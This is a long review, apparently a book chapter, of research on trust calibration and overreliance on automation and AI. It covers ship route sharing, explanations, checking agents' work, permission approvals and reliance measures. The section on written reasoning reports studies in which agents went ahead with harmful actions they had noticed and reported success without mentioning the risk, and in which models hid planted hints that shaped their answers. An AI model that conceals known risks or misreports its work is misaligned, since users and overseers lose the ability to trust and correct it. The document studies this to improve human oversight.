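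Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, tested route sharing between ships with 24 experienced navigators in bridge simulators in Gothenburg and Southampton. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, had worried that crews would rely on the shared routes to avoid collisions instead of on radar and the view from the window. The navigators worked through six half-hour situations with three ships in each, in calm weather and good visibility. In each situation, half of the navigators had the shared routes.

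In one situation south of the Isle of Wight, the radar showed no danger, but the shared routes showed that all three ships would arrive at the same place. Route sharing can solve this kind of problem. Radar projects a ship's present course, so it can't show a turn the ship hasn't started.

All the navigators used the shared routes whenever they had them, and in 68 of 71 questionnaires they said that the routes had improved their awareness of the situation. When asked at the end of the day, 16 of the 24 said the information was trustworthy most of the time, one said it always was, and none said it never was. But 14 saw a high or extremely high risk that navigators would rely on the information too much, and 17 thought it at least somewhat likely that crews would rely more on the chart and less on radar and their own eyes when judging the risk of collision.

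Their behaviour was mixed. Distances in the table are averages in nautical miles.

| | Distance when taking action | Closest distance afterwards | Breaches of the collision regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations, no shared routes | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2 |
| All situations, shared routes | 4.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Crossing situations, no shared routes | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Crossing situations, shared routes | 5.2 | 1.3 | 8 |

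With shared routes, the navigators acted earlier and passed each other at a greater distance, but they also broke the rules more often (11 against 2 in about the same number of runs). Aylward and colleagues warn that they had too little data for statistical conclusions. The ships in each simulation were also reacting to one another, so one navigator's unusual manoeuvre could have prompted another's. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

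Navigators can keep wider distances and still breach the regulations. The researchers counted a breach when a navigator acted against the regulations within 3.5 nautical miles of the other ship and less than 12 minutes before the closest approach, even if the two crews had agreed on the manoeuvre by radio. A navigator who can see that the other ship will soon turn away may decide that she doesn't need to give way. If the other ship does turn, they pass safely, but she has still broken a rule. In the Dover Strait situation, the shared routes suggested that no ships would come close if they all kept to their plans, but a navigator who acted on that could still breach the regulations.

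Under the regulations, each crew knows what to expect of the other without exchanging plans, much as with the coordinated advisories for two aircraft. A breach of the regulations that works for two ships sharing their routes can confuse a third ship that doesn't have those routes. It also depends on the other crew keeping to its plan, and a ship that changes course keeps broadcasting its old route until someone on board updates it. The researchers thought it hardly conceivable that a busy crew would update the route in traffic.

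Suppose the supervisor in the ferry encounter sees from the ferry's shared route that it is due to turn away in 10 minutes, so she decides not to give way. The ferry's master then decides to go straight on and doesn't update the route. She finds out only when the ferry doesn't turn. By then the ships are 2.8 nautical miles apart instead of 5.7, and she has 10 minutes left instead of 20. That is still enough time for a turn, but it might not be in a strait with other ships nearby.

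An autonomous ship could broadcast its route directly from the plan it is steering by, which would remove the delay. The receiving ship's chart could also compare the shared route with the other ship's actual course and mark the route as unreliable when the two diverge. Even with both measures, a navigator would not know in advance that the other ship was about to change its route, so she would still have to give way when the regulations require it.

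## Explaining the advice and actions of AI systems

A navigator who doubts the route another ship has shared can watch where the ship goes, but someone reading an AI system's diagnosis, or its plan for changing a company's software, has no movement to check. Often they have only the system's own explanation to help them judge it, and explanations have a mixed record.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that save effort

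In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer law school entrance questions and judge the tone of reviews, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, cite a 2020 study in which too much information about a model led people to follow both its correct and incorrect decisions more often.

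In the main reply, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the exit. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, but on hard ones they reduced overreliance if they were easy to follow.

These results are compatible. Anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, so a wrong answer is easy to catch. To check a written justification for an answer to a law question, the reader still has to work through the law, and the justification for a wrong answer can sound just as good.

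When answers are easier to check, fewer of them are worth accepting unchecked. In the earlier example from Bansal and colleagues' model of effort, an explanation that cut the work of solving the problem to a quarter would raise the threshold for accepting the AI's answer from 70% to 77.5%.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

A designer can tell people where the AI tends to go wrong instead of justifying each answer. Behzad and colleagues tested this with 272 Americans, who judged from details such as age, education and working hours whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, the participants judged 40 more for a bonus and found out after each one whether they had been right.

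One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One of these groups saw only the predictions, and another was also told that accuracy rate. A third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and a fourth saw how often the AI was right about similar people. The researchers got this last figure from a second, simpler model trained on the AI's mistakes.

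People working alone were right 78.0% of the time. Seeing the AI's predictions raised this to 79.0%, and knowing its overall accuracy raised it to 79.6%. The group that saw the AI's accuracy for similar people reached 81.5%, and the group that saw its confidence reached 82.5%. Only those last two groups did significantly better than the people working alone, a group recruited separately. The gain is small, since the AI alone would have scored 80%.

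The acceptance rates are more informative. The AI made eight errors in the 40 cases. The researchers chose these errors so that the figure on the screen was below 80% for four, which was a fair warning, and above 80% for the other four, which was misleading. The table converts their statistical results into percentages, assuming that people who saw only the predictions accepted 80% of each kind.

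| Prediction | Prediction only | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| Wrong, with a fair warning | 80% | 71% | 69% |
| Wrong, with a misleading figure | 80% | 92% | 88% |

Showing people the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people helped them accept correct predictions and catch the errors that came with a warning. It also made them more likely to accept errors the AI made with high confidence, so across all eight errors the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. Behzad and colleagues think that showing accuracy for similar people calibrates trust slightly better than showing confidence, but the differences between those two groups were not statistically significant.

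The reliability of a disclosure like this depends on its figures. The second model was just 66% accurate at predicting whether the first would be right. In a real product, the share of errors that carry a warning is not set at exactly half, so the maker has to measure it.

General warnings given in advance seem to have less effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 15 pictures of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK without medical expertise. Each picture came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, five groups received different introductions. The first group saw no examples, the second saw two confident predictions, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and was shown that slightly rotating,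 blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot.

Only the demonstration of this weakness reliably changed people's case-by-case ratings, mainly in comparison with having no examples. The effect did not appear in a general trust questionnaire at the end once the researchers allowed for people's existing tendency to trust. Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right, unlike those in Behzad and colleagues' study, who found out after every case.

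Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases a person saw, one of five, explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust ratings and the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Much of that difference probably comes from the measure. If everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100, people whose AI was right in 70% of cases look perfectly calibrated and people whose AI was right in 50% look too trusting. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves and the introduction explained 5.4%, so both had modest effects. The participants also only gave ratings and did not have to decide whether to see a doctor.

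### Overreliance on language models

The income predictor gave one of two answers, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind most current assistants, can produce a page of advice that is mostly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes overreliance harder to notice and measure. These models state invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones, and they tend to agree with the user. In one instance, lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

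Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to identify cases of overreliance among 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. These cases grew in number between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, but they made up a substantial share of all reports throughout. The growth therefore isn't evidence that people have become more careless. The reports also don't show how often people relied on AI without checking and came to no harm.

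### Checking an agent's work

An AI *agent* is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or use a web browser. Its user often gets a finished result and a long record of the steps taken. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how well such records help people find mistakes.

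In the first study, people used an agent called Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices. Excluding runs that failed for technical reasons, they and the agent got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the prices in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the record, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

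The second study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short account linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People who missed an error often said the process had looked reasonable. The researchers didn't balance the tasks across the three kinds of summary, so the ranking is tentative.

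The third study put an improved checklist beside the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. This made checking easier, which should have reduced overreliance, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident than people without the checklist.

Accuracy may not have improved because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Easier checking helps when people check against something other than the agent's own account. With only 12 participants, though, the study may have been too small to detect a real improvement in accuracy.

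Programmers can check a coding agent's work by running it, but they still often miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six small Python programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the tests provided. The instructions stated that these tests covered only basic functions, but participants still missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

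Time spent on a task was a better sign of careful checking than confidence was. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In two other tasks, the tests failed visibly. People caught half of the hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people careful for only the next task, though the 11 cases came from just six people.

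### How people approve agents' actions

Many agents ask for permission before they act, and their developers can record the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

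Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes people let through, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start.

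People provide less step-by-step oversight on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. This could be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless, so the company also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

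The company published these results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so real developers may be more careful. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the automatic check would block.

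Other research makes the low figure more plausible. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. People may therefore keep approving requests out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Requests for approval can also be too obscure for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

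Asking people to review actions more often does not solve the problem if their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention needed for a dangerous one. This result comes from modelling, not from observing reviewers, but it is consistent with the testers' decline over a session.

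*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions go ahead, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. It also suggests making mistakes reversible, so that safety depends less on catching every problem beforehand. Only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did, which means many teams would struggle to find out what had gone wrong.

### Why written reasoning is not a planned path

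An autonomous ship can display its planned track using the same data that steers it, so designers can require the display to be accurate. A language model usually has no separate plan to display. It generates its reasoning as text, then generates the command in the same way. The reasoning can influence the command, but so can factors that the text leaves out.

Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent's explanation may be incomplete, composed after the fact, or unfaithful to the process that produced the action. The explanation's tone is little help in identifying these problems. Although a colleague who is unsure will often say so, current models write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they write.

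AI laboratories reported in 2025 that, in their own tests, models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Those models are now old and the rates will have changed, but nobody can assume that newer models always write down what influenced them.

A model can also correctly identify a problem in its reasoning and fail to prevent it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks in which a fact the agent had already seen on screen meant that going ahead would harm someone. When the agents acted without first writing out their reasoning, they never mentioned the fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs. When they did write it out, some agents connected the fact to the action and noted a potential safety issue, but went ahead anyway and reported success without telling the user about the issue.

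When asked about the action, the agents said they should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the fact was on the current screen, but in only 2–14% if it had appeared several screens earlier. A supervisor who finds no mention of danger in an agent's reasoning therefore has little evidence that the action is safe.

The exact command awaiting approval is the closest equivalent to a ship's planned track, because it is what the software will run. But a command such as "python3 setup.py" may not reveal its effects. A better display would list the files that the command would change or the people who would receive a message. The software that carries out the command should produce this list, since a description by the model could repeat the model's mistake.

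### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Everything so far assumes that people should match their trust to what a system can do. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this aim gets in the way of people and AI adapting to each other. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, but there are no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Knowing that she followed correct advice is little help in judging whether she decided well.

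Benk and Sokol's argument depends on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the possible situations and outcomes are known, even if their probabilities aren't. In a *large-world* problem, some of them can't be known in advance. Measuring calibration requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, a standard that stays the same, and a fixed set of options. Benk and Sokol say that large-world problems often lack all of these, and that an AI may even change what its user wants.

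They add that relying on advice is only one way of handling uncertainty. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or follow a rule she had set beforehand. Before choosing, she has to work out which goals and options matter. An AI could help with that, but research on trust mostly looks at whether people accept its final recommendation.

The example of the hiker is weaker than it seems, because Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already covers it. The tool was good at finding short paths, but she relied on it to keep her safe in a storm. If her trust had matched its ability to do that, it would have been low. The example counts mainly against experiments that treat following correct advice as proof of good calibration.

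The claim that tasks can lack a clear correct answer has better support. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change their idea of a correct result while the agent was working. The researchers also had to accept "insufficient information" as a valid answer to several tasks they had expected to mark right or wrong.

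Many failures are not like that, however. The hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study broke stated requirements, and discussing goals would not have made the code work. Calling the programmers overconfident requires comparing their confidence with a known answer, the kind of comparison Benk and Sokol want the field to depend on less.

Benk and Sokol also claim more in their title than they show. They report no experiment and don't establish that aiming for calibrated trust leads to worse decisions. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but object to it as a general-purpose goal. They also concede that judging decisions by the process is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful. They respond to Guo and colleagues' more rigorous measure of reliance by arguing that it works only once someone has defined the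 problem. That is a fair limit, but for many requests to run a command, the user has already defined it.

The argument is most useful for deciding when an agent should consult a person. Claude Code's users approved nearly every request to act but rejected 39% of its plans. A plan is easier to read than a command, and at that stage the goal is still open to discussion. People may also reject a plan simply to ask for changes, so the figure doesn't prove that they review plans well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, instead of only asking about individual actions. In the hiker's case, the tool would ask whether she wants the fastest path or the most sheltered one before recommending either.

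## Testing for overreliance and underreliance, and correcting them

Where a task has a right answer, testers can find out whether people rely on a system too much or too little. Suppose a shipping company wants to know this about the supervisors who watch its autonomous ships from shore. It could test them in a simulator, in six steps:

1. Establish where the system is reliable. Engineers run it alone through many encounters and count how often it is right in open water, in heavy traffic, in fog and with a failed sensor.
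2. Sample easy cases, hard cases and cases outside the system's limits. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) argues that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the range of situations she has met, not just by distance. The same goes for a test, because 200 crossings in clear weather can't show how a supervisor behaves in fog.
3. Record the supervisor's own plan before she sees the system's, if there is time.
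4. Include failure trials, in which the system or its display is deliberately wrong.
5. Repeat the test after people have used the system for some weeks or months.
6. Report what people did when the system was right separately from what they did when it was wrong, and report outcomes such as passing distance as well.

Unless the supervisor records her own plan first, the company can't tell whether the system changed her mind or just agreed with her. Guo and colleagues add that the plan allows a comparison with the best result anyone could get by combining her information with the system's. In an emergency there is no time to record a plan, so testers need a comparison group that faces the same cases without the system. Having to commit to a plan may also make people more careful than they are at work, so the company could ask for one in only half of the encounters and check whether acceptance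 differs.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations improve appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That small fall could be chance, but the experiment found no sign that explanations helped people catch errors. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the overall score for appropriate reliance.

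### Designing failure trials

A supervisor may handle every failure that the system warns her about and still miss the others, so a test should include both kinds. It should cover wrong plans that the display gives her enough information to catch, sound plans paired with incorrect displays, and cases in which the system exceeds its limits without warning.

A good test is expensive because failures have to be rare enough that people don't come to expect them. The first failure is the most informative, because people may change their behaviour afterwards, as one group in the Leeds crossing experiment did after a single false signal. A company therefore learns more from many supervisors who each experience one failure late in a long session than from a few who each experience ten.

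If 20 supervisors each face one failure and all of them catch it, the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 14%. At a 14% miss rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misses among 20 supervisors. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the company would need 59 supervisors and no misses.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and gaze

Questionnaires are cheap and measure trust as an attitude more directly than any other method, but they predict a particular person's behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they trusted and relied on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variance in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions tended to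 give lower ratings.

Srinivasan and Thomason (*Adjust for Trust*, 2025) found much higher correlations, of 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and switching to an AI's answer. They asked people to rate their trust after every decision, which probably raised the correlations. They also grouped the decisions by trust rating and averaged each group before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the variation between individuals. Their results are good evidence that people switch more when trust is high, but they don't show that a tester can predict one supervisor's next decision from her rating.

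Even an accurate measure of trust can't show whether reliance was appropriate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Behaviour is closer to what matters for safety, but testers have to guess the reason for it. A supervisor who accepts a plan may trust the system, or she may be busy with another ship. Some common measures also ignore whether the advice was right, so they show how much people rely on a system but not whether they should. Two examples from Ibrahim and colleagues are the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the *weight of advice*, which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a numerical scale.

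Eye tracking can show whether someone checked anything before deciding. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they monitored the automation. But eye tracking alone would not have singled out the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at. It is most useful in a failure trial, where it can distinguish a supervisor who never looked at the evidence of an error from one who looked and misjudged it. The first supervisor needs a more noticeable display, and the second needs a better explanation or more training.

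### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use the person's first answer. Both leave out cases where she and the AI agreed from the start, because her final answer then can't show whose judgement she relied on.

*Relative AI reliance* covers cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the right advice. *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which she kept her right answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives both as formulas:

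relative AI reliance = switched to right advice ÷ (switched to right advice + kept a wrong answer)

relative self-reliance = kept a right answer ÷ (kept a right answer + switched to wrong advice)

The figures in this table are invented. A supervisor goes through 200 simulated encounters, is trained, and then goes through 200 similar ones. In each encounter, she finally chooses either her own plan or the system's.

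| Her first plan | System's plan | Encounters | Right in the end, before training | Right in the end, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 36 | 27 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Right | Right | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, her relative AI reliance is 27 ÷ 36, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. She switched to the system's plan in three-quarters of the disagreements whether the system was right or wrong, so she showed no ability to tell the two apart. The two measures add up to 100% whenever someone switches equally often in both cases. The problem is hard to see in her overall record because she ended up with the system's plan in 171 of the 180 encounters where it was right, and in 144 of those she had already chosen it herself.

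After training, the measures are 83% and 63%. Their sum has risen well above 100%, so she has become better at telling right plans from wrong ones. She is now right in 184 encounters, up from 175, and for the first time does better than the system alone, which would be right in 180.

A change that raises one measure and lowers the other may only have made people more willing to follow advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern with explanations that included examples. They raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based on features alone, and lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The ranges are too wide to show whether people gained or lost overall, but reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

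The measures also leave out the four encounters in which she and the system were both wrong. These may be the most dangerous, since nobody objects to the plan, and they become more common when people and systems make the same mistakes. A report should count them separately. Relative self-reliance is also based on few cases when the system is rarely wrong. If the system were right 99% of the time, 200 ordinary encounters would include about two errors, so the company would have to add failures deliberately or pool results from many supervisors.

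Researchers have quickly adopted these measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. But twenty also used participants without relevant expertise, and few tracked how reliance changed over time.

### What researchers mean when they say trust is calibrated

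Weak measurement has limited what earlier research can show. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust. It excludes studies that tried to raise trust without considering what the system could do. Many of these were in healthcare, and only two medical papers met the criteria.

Researchers most often called trust calibrated if people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. But people can rank two systems correctly and still trust the worse one far too much. For example, they might rate their trust at 95 out of 100 for a system that is right 90% of the time, and at 85 for one that is right 60% of the time.

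Other researchers calculated how closely trust followed changes in reliability. That is an improvement, but someone whose trust rises and falls with reliability may still react too strongly or too weakly. Eighteen papers instead compared people's behaviour with the ideal. In one, Jensen and colleagues had people search images for dangerous vehicles and let them delegate some to an automated aid. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could define how many images people should ideally delegate. For example, 18 might be too many and 10 too few. This comes closest to measuring overreliance, though people may also have delegated to save effort.

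As a result, many claims that a display "improved calibration" mean only that people could tell a good system from a bad one. Wischnewski and colleagues also found no field studies among the 96 papers, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

### How trust rises and falls with use

A single test also misses how trust changes as people use a system. In two driving simulator experiments in Germany, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 throughout a drive in a Level 3 car. The car overtook other vehicles on a motorway while the participants played a game on a tablet.

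In the first experiment, trust among the 31 participants rose gradually while nothing went wrong. The automation then malfunctioned for 16 of them, and the car signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next successful overtaking. A routine request to take over also lowered trust briefly. After a second request, trust was still falling when the drive ended.

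In the second experiment, with 47 people, some learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they also practised a malfunction. When the real one came, their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among people who had been told little fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning did not noticeably lower trust at the start. Everyone in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, but without hearing the reason for it, and their trust still fell. This suggests that the explanation helped more than the practice did.

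The groups that experienced the malfunction in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and the malfunction was harmless. A steady trust rating may also be poorly calibrated. If a driver already knows that glare can stop the car, another stop caused by glare gives her little reason to change how much she trusts it. After a failure nobody predicted, her trust should fall, and an explanation that prevented this would do harm.

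Trust can fall even when the system doesn't fail. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) studied how much 26 people with varying experience at sea trusted an autonomous ship as it responded to a vessel approaching from starboard. Trust built up during routine sailing, dropped sharply while the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. People trusted the ship more when it followed the collision regulations and acted at the right time, and less when it turned late or very early.

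The drop in trust may be reasonable, since a mistake would matter most during the manoeuvre. The researchers would have missed the drop if they had asked only at the end. A rating can't show whether participants would have overruled a bad turn, so a company would still need to run failure trials both during the manoeuvre, when trust is lowest, and during the quiet sailing before it.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

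Many researchers believe that people lose trust faster than they gain it. A simple rule for how trust changes helps in judging the evidence. Let *T* be a supervisor's trust, measured as the percentage of the time she expects the system to be right. After a success, *T* rises by a tenth of the gap between *T* and 100%. After a failure, *T* falls by a tenth of its value.

If she starts at 50%, one success takes her to 55% and another to 59.5%. A failure then brings her down to about 53.6%. Once she reaches 90%, a success adds only 1 point and a failure takes away 9, because a failure is more surprising when she expects success. The rule still treats the two evenly, and if the system is right 90% of the time, her trust will average 90% in the long run. Researchers therefore can't show that people overreact to failures just by finding that trust falls further than it rises.

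If she overreacts and loses 15% of her trust after each failure instead of 10%, a failure when her trust is at 90% lowers it to 76.5%, and she needs nine successes in a row to get back above 90%. Her long-run average trust in the same system is still about 86%, which is only mild undertrust.

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which larger losses per failure did not necessarily produce larger losses overall. The study was a simulation with no human participants. The paper cites a 2021 meta-analysis for the figure that failures change trust about 1.5 times as much as successes, but it says in one place that the meta-analysis covered 69 studies and in another that it covered 142, so the 1.5 figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

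A study described by Wischnewski and colleagues is better evidence of overreaction. People whose system went from perfect to 80% reliable rated it as less reliable than people whose system had been 80% reliable all along. The updating rule can't produce this result, even if each failure lowers trust by more, because trust that started higher would fall toward the same level but not below it. People may have judged the system against its own earlier performance. If a company releases an update that makes a system less reliable, supervisors may therefore reject more of the system's advice than they should.

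The rule's main weakness is that it uses a single number for trust, which leads to what Lee and See call poor resolution. If the system is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, and one encounter in 20 happens in fog, a supervisor who follows the rule will end up trusting it about 97% in both conditions. She has to learn a separate figure for fog, because more practice with the same mix of weather won't correct the error.

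### Why a general warning can make things worse

The test results should guide the choice of correction. In the invented example, the supervisor switched to the system's plan in 75% of disagreements before training. If the company told her to be more sceptical and she then switched in only half of them, she would adopt 18 of the system's correct plans instead of 27 and keep 8 correct plans of her own instead of 4. She would be right in 170 encounters, five fewer than before. The warning would be worthwhile only if wrongly accepting a plan did more than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one.

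A warning like this changes how readily she accepts the system's plans without improving her ability to tell good plans from bad ones. To raise both measures at once, she needs information that differs between the good plans and the bad ones.

### Training and advance notice

Training can provide this if it covers the situations in which the system's reliability changes. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. But they forgot the limits that they had read about and never encountered on the road. A supervisor who reads once about the system's limits in fog and then sails in clear weather for two months may forget them too, which is an argument for practising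 rare failures repeatedly in a simulator.

The evidence that varied training works better than uniform training is still mostly indirect. The company could test this by training two groups for the same number of hours, one on a narrow set of encounters and one on a wide set, and then giving both the same failure trials. The trials should include situations that neither group practised. Otherwise, supervisors may do well only because they memorised the failures from training.

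Telling people about a system's limits in advance costs less than training. In an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, information about what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do reduced accidents with a low-capability vehicle and raised trust in it. That rise in trust could be mistaken for overconfidence if accidents weren't also measured. Advance notice was not enough for the Volvo drivers, however, so it works best when people also practise acting on the limit.

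### Displays that respond to a person's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI assistant that changed its behaviour according to how much people trusted it. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, made a final decision and found out whether each answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

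The doctors made worse decisions when their trust in the AI was very high or very low. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting reasons cut underreliance by 13% to 31% in low-trust decisions, and the opposing reasons cut overreliance by 10% to 23% in high-trust decisions. Both also made final decisions more accurate. Always showing the same explanations was less useful, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

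Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw supporting reasons couldn't give a final answer for 15 seconds, and in a separate experiment a ten-second pause alone reduced overreliance when trust was high. A false message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help people who trusted it too little.

The method is hard to use outside a laboratory. It depended on people rating their trust after every decision, because the way they used the system did not reveal their trust accurately enough to replace the ratings. A supervisor could hardly stop to give a rating during an avoidance manoeuvre. The participants also learned the right answer each time, which rarely happens so quickly at work.

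A system can respond to people's behaviour instead of estimating their trust. Okamura and Yamada showed people a cue only when they relied on the system while it was inaccurate or failed to rely on it while it was accurate. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, these people performed better than people who saw the system's reliability all the time. On a ship, the equivalent would be an alert when fog has made the system less reliable and the supervisor is still accepting its plans without opening the sensor display. The alert needs a good estimate of the system's current reliability, so it would miss the silent failures that the supervisor is there to catch.

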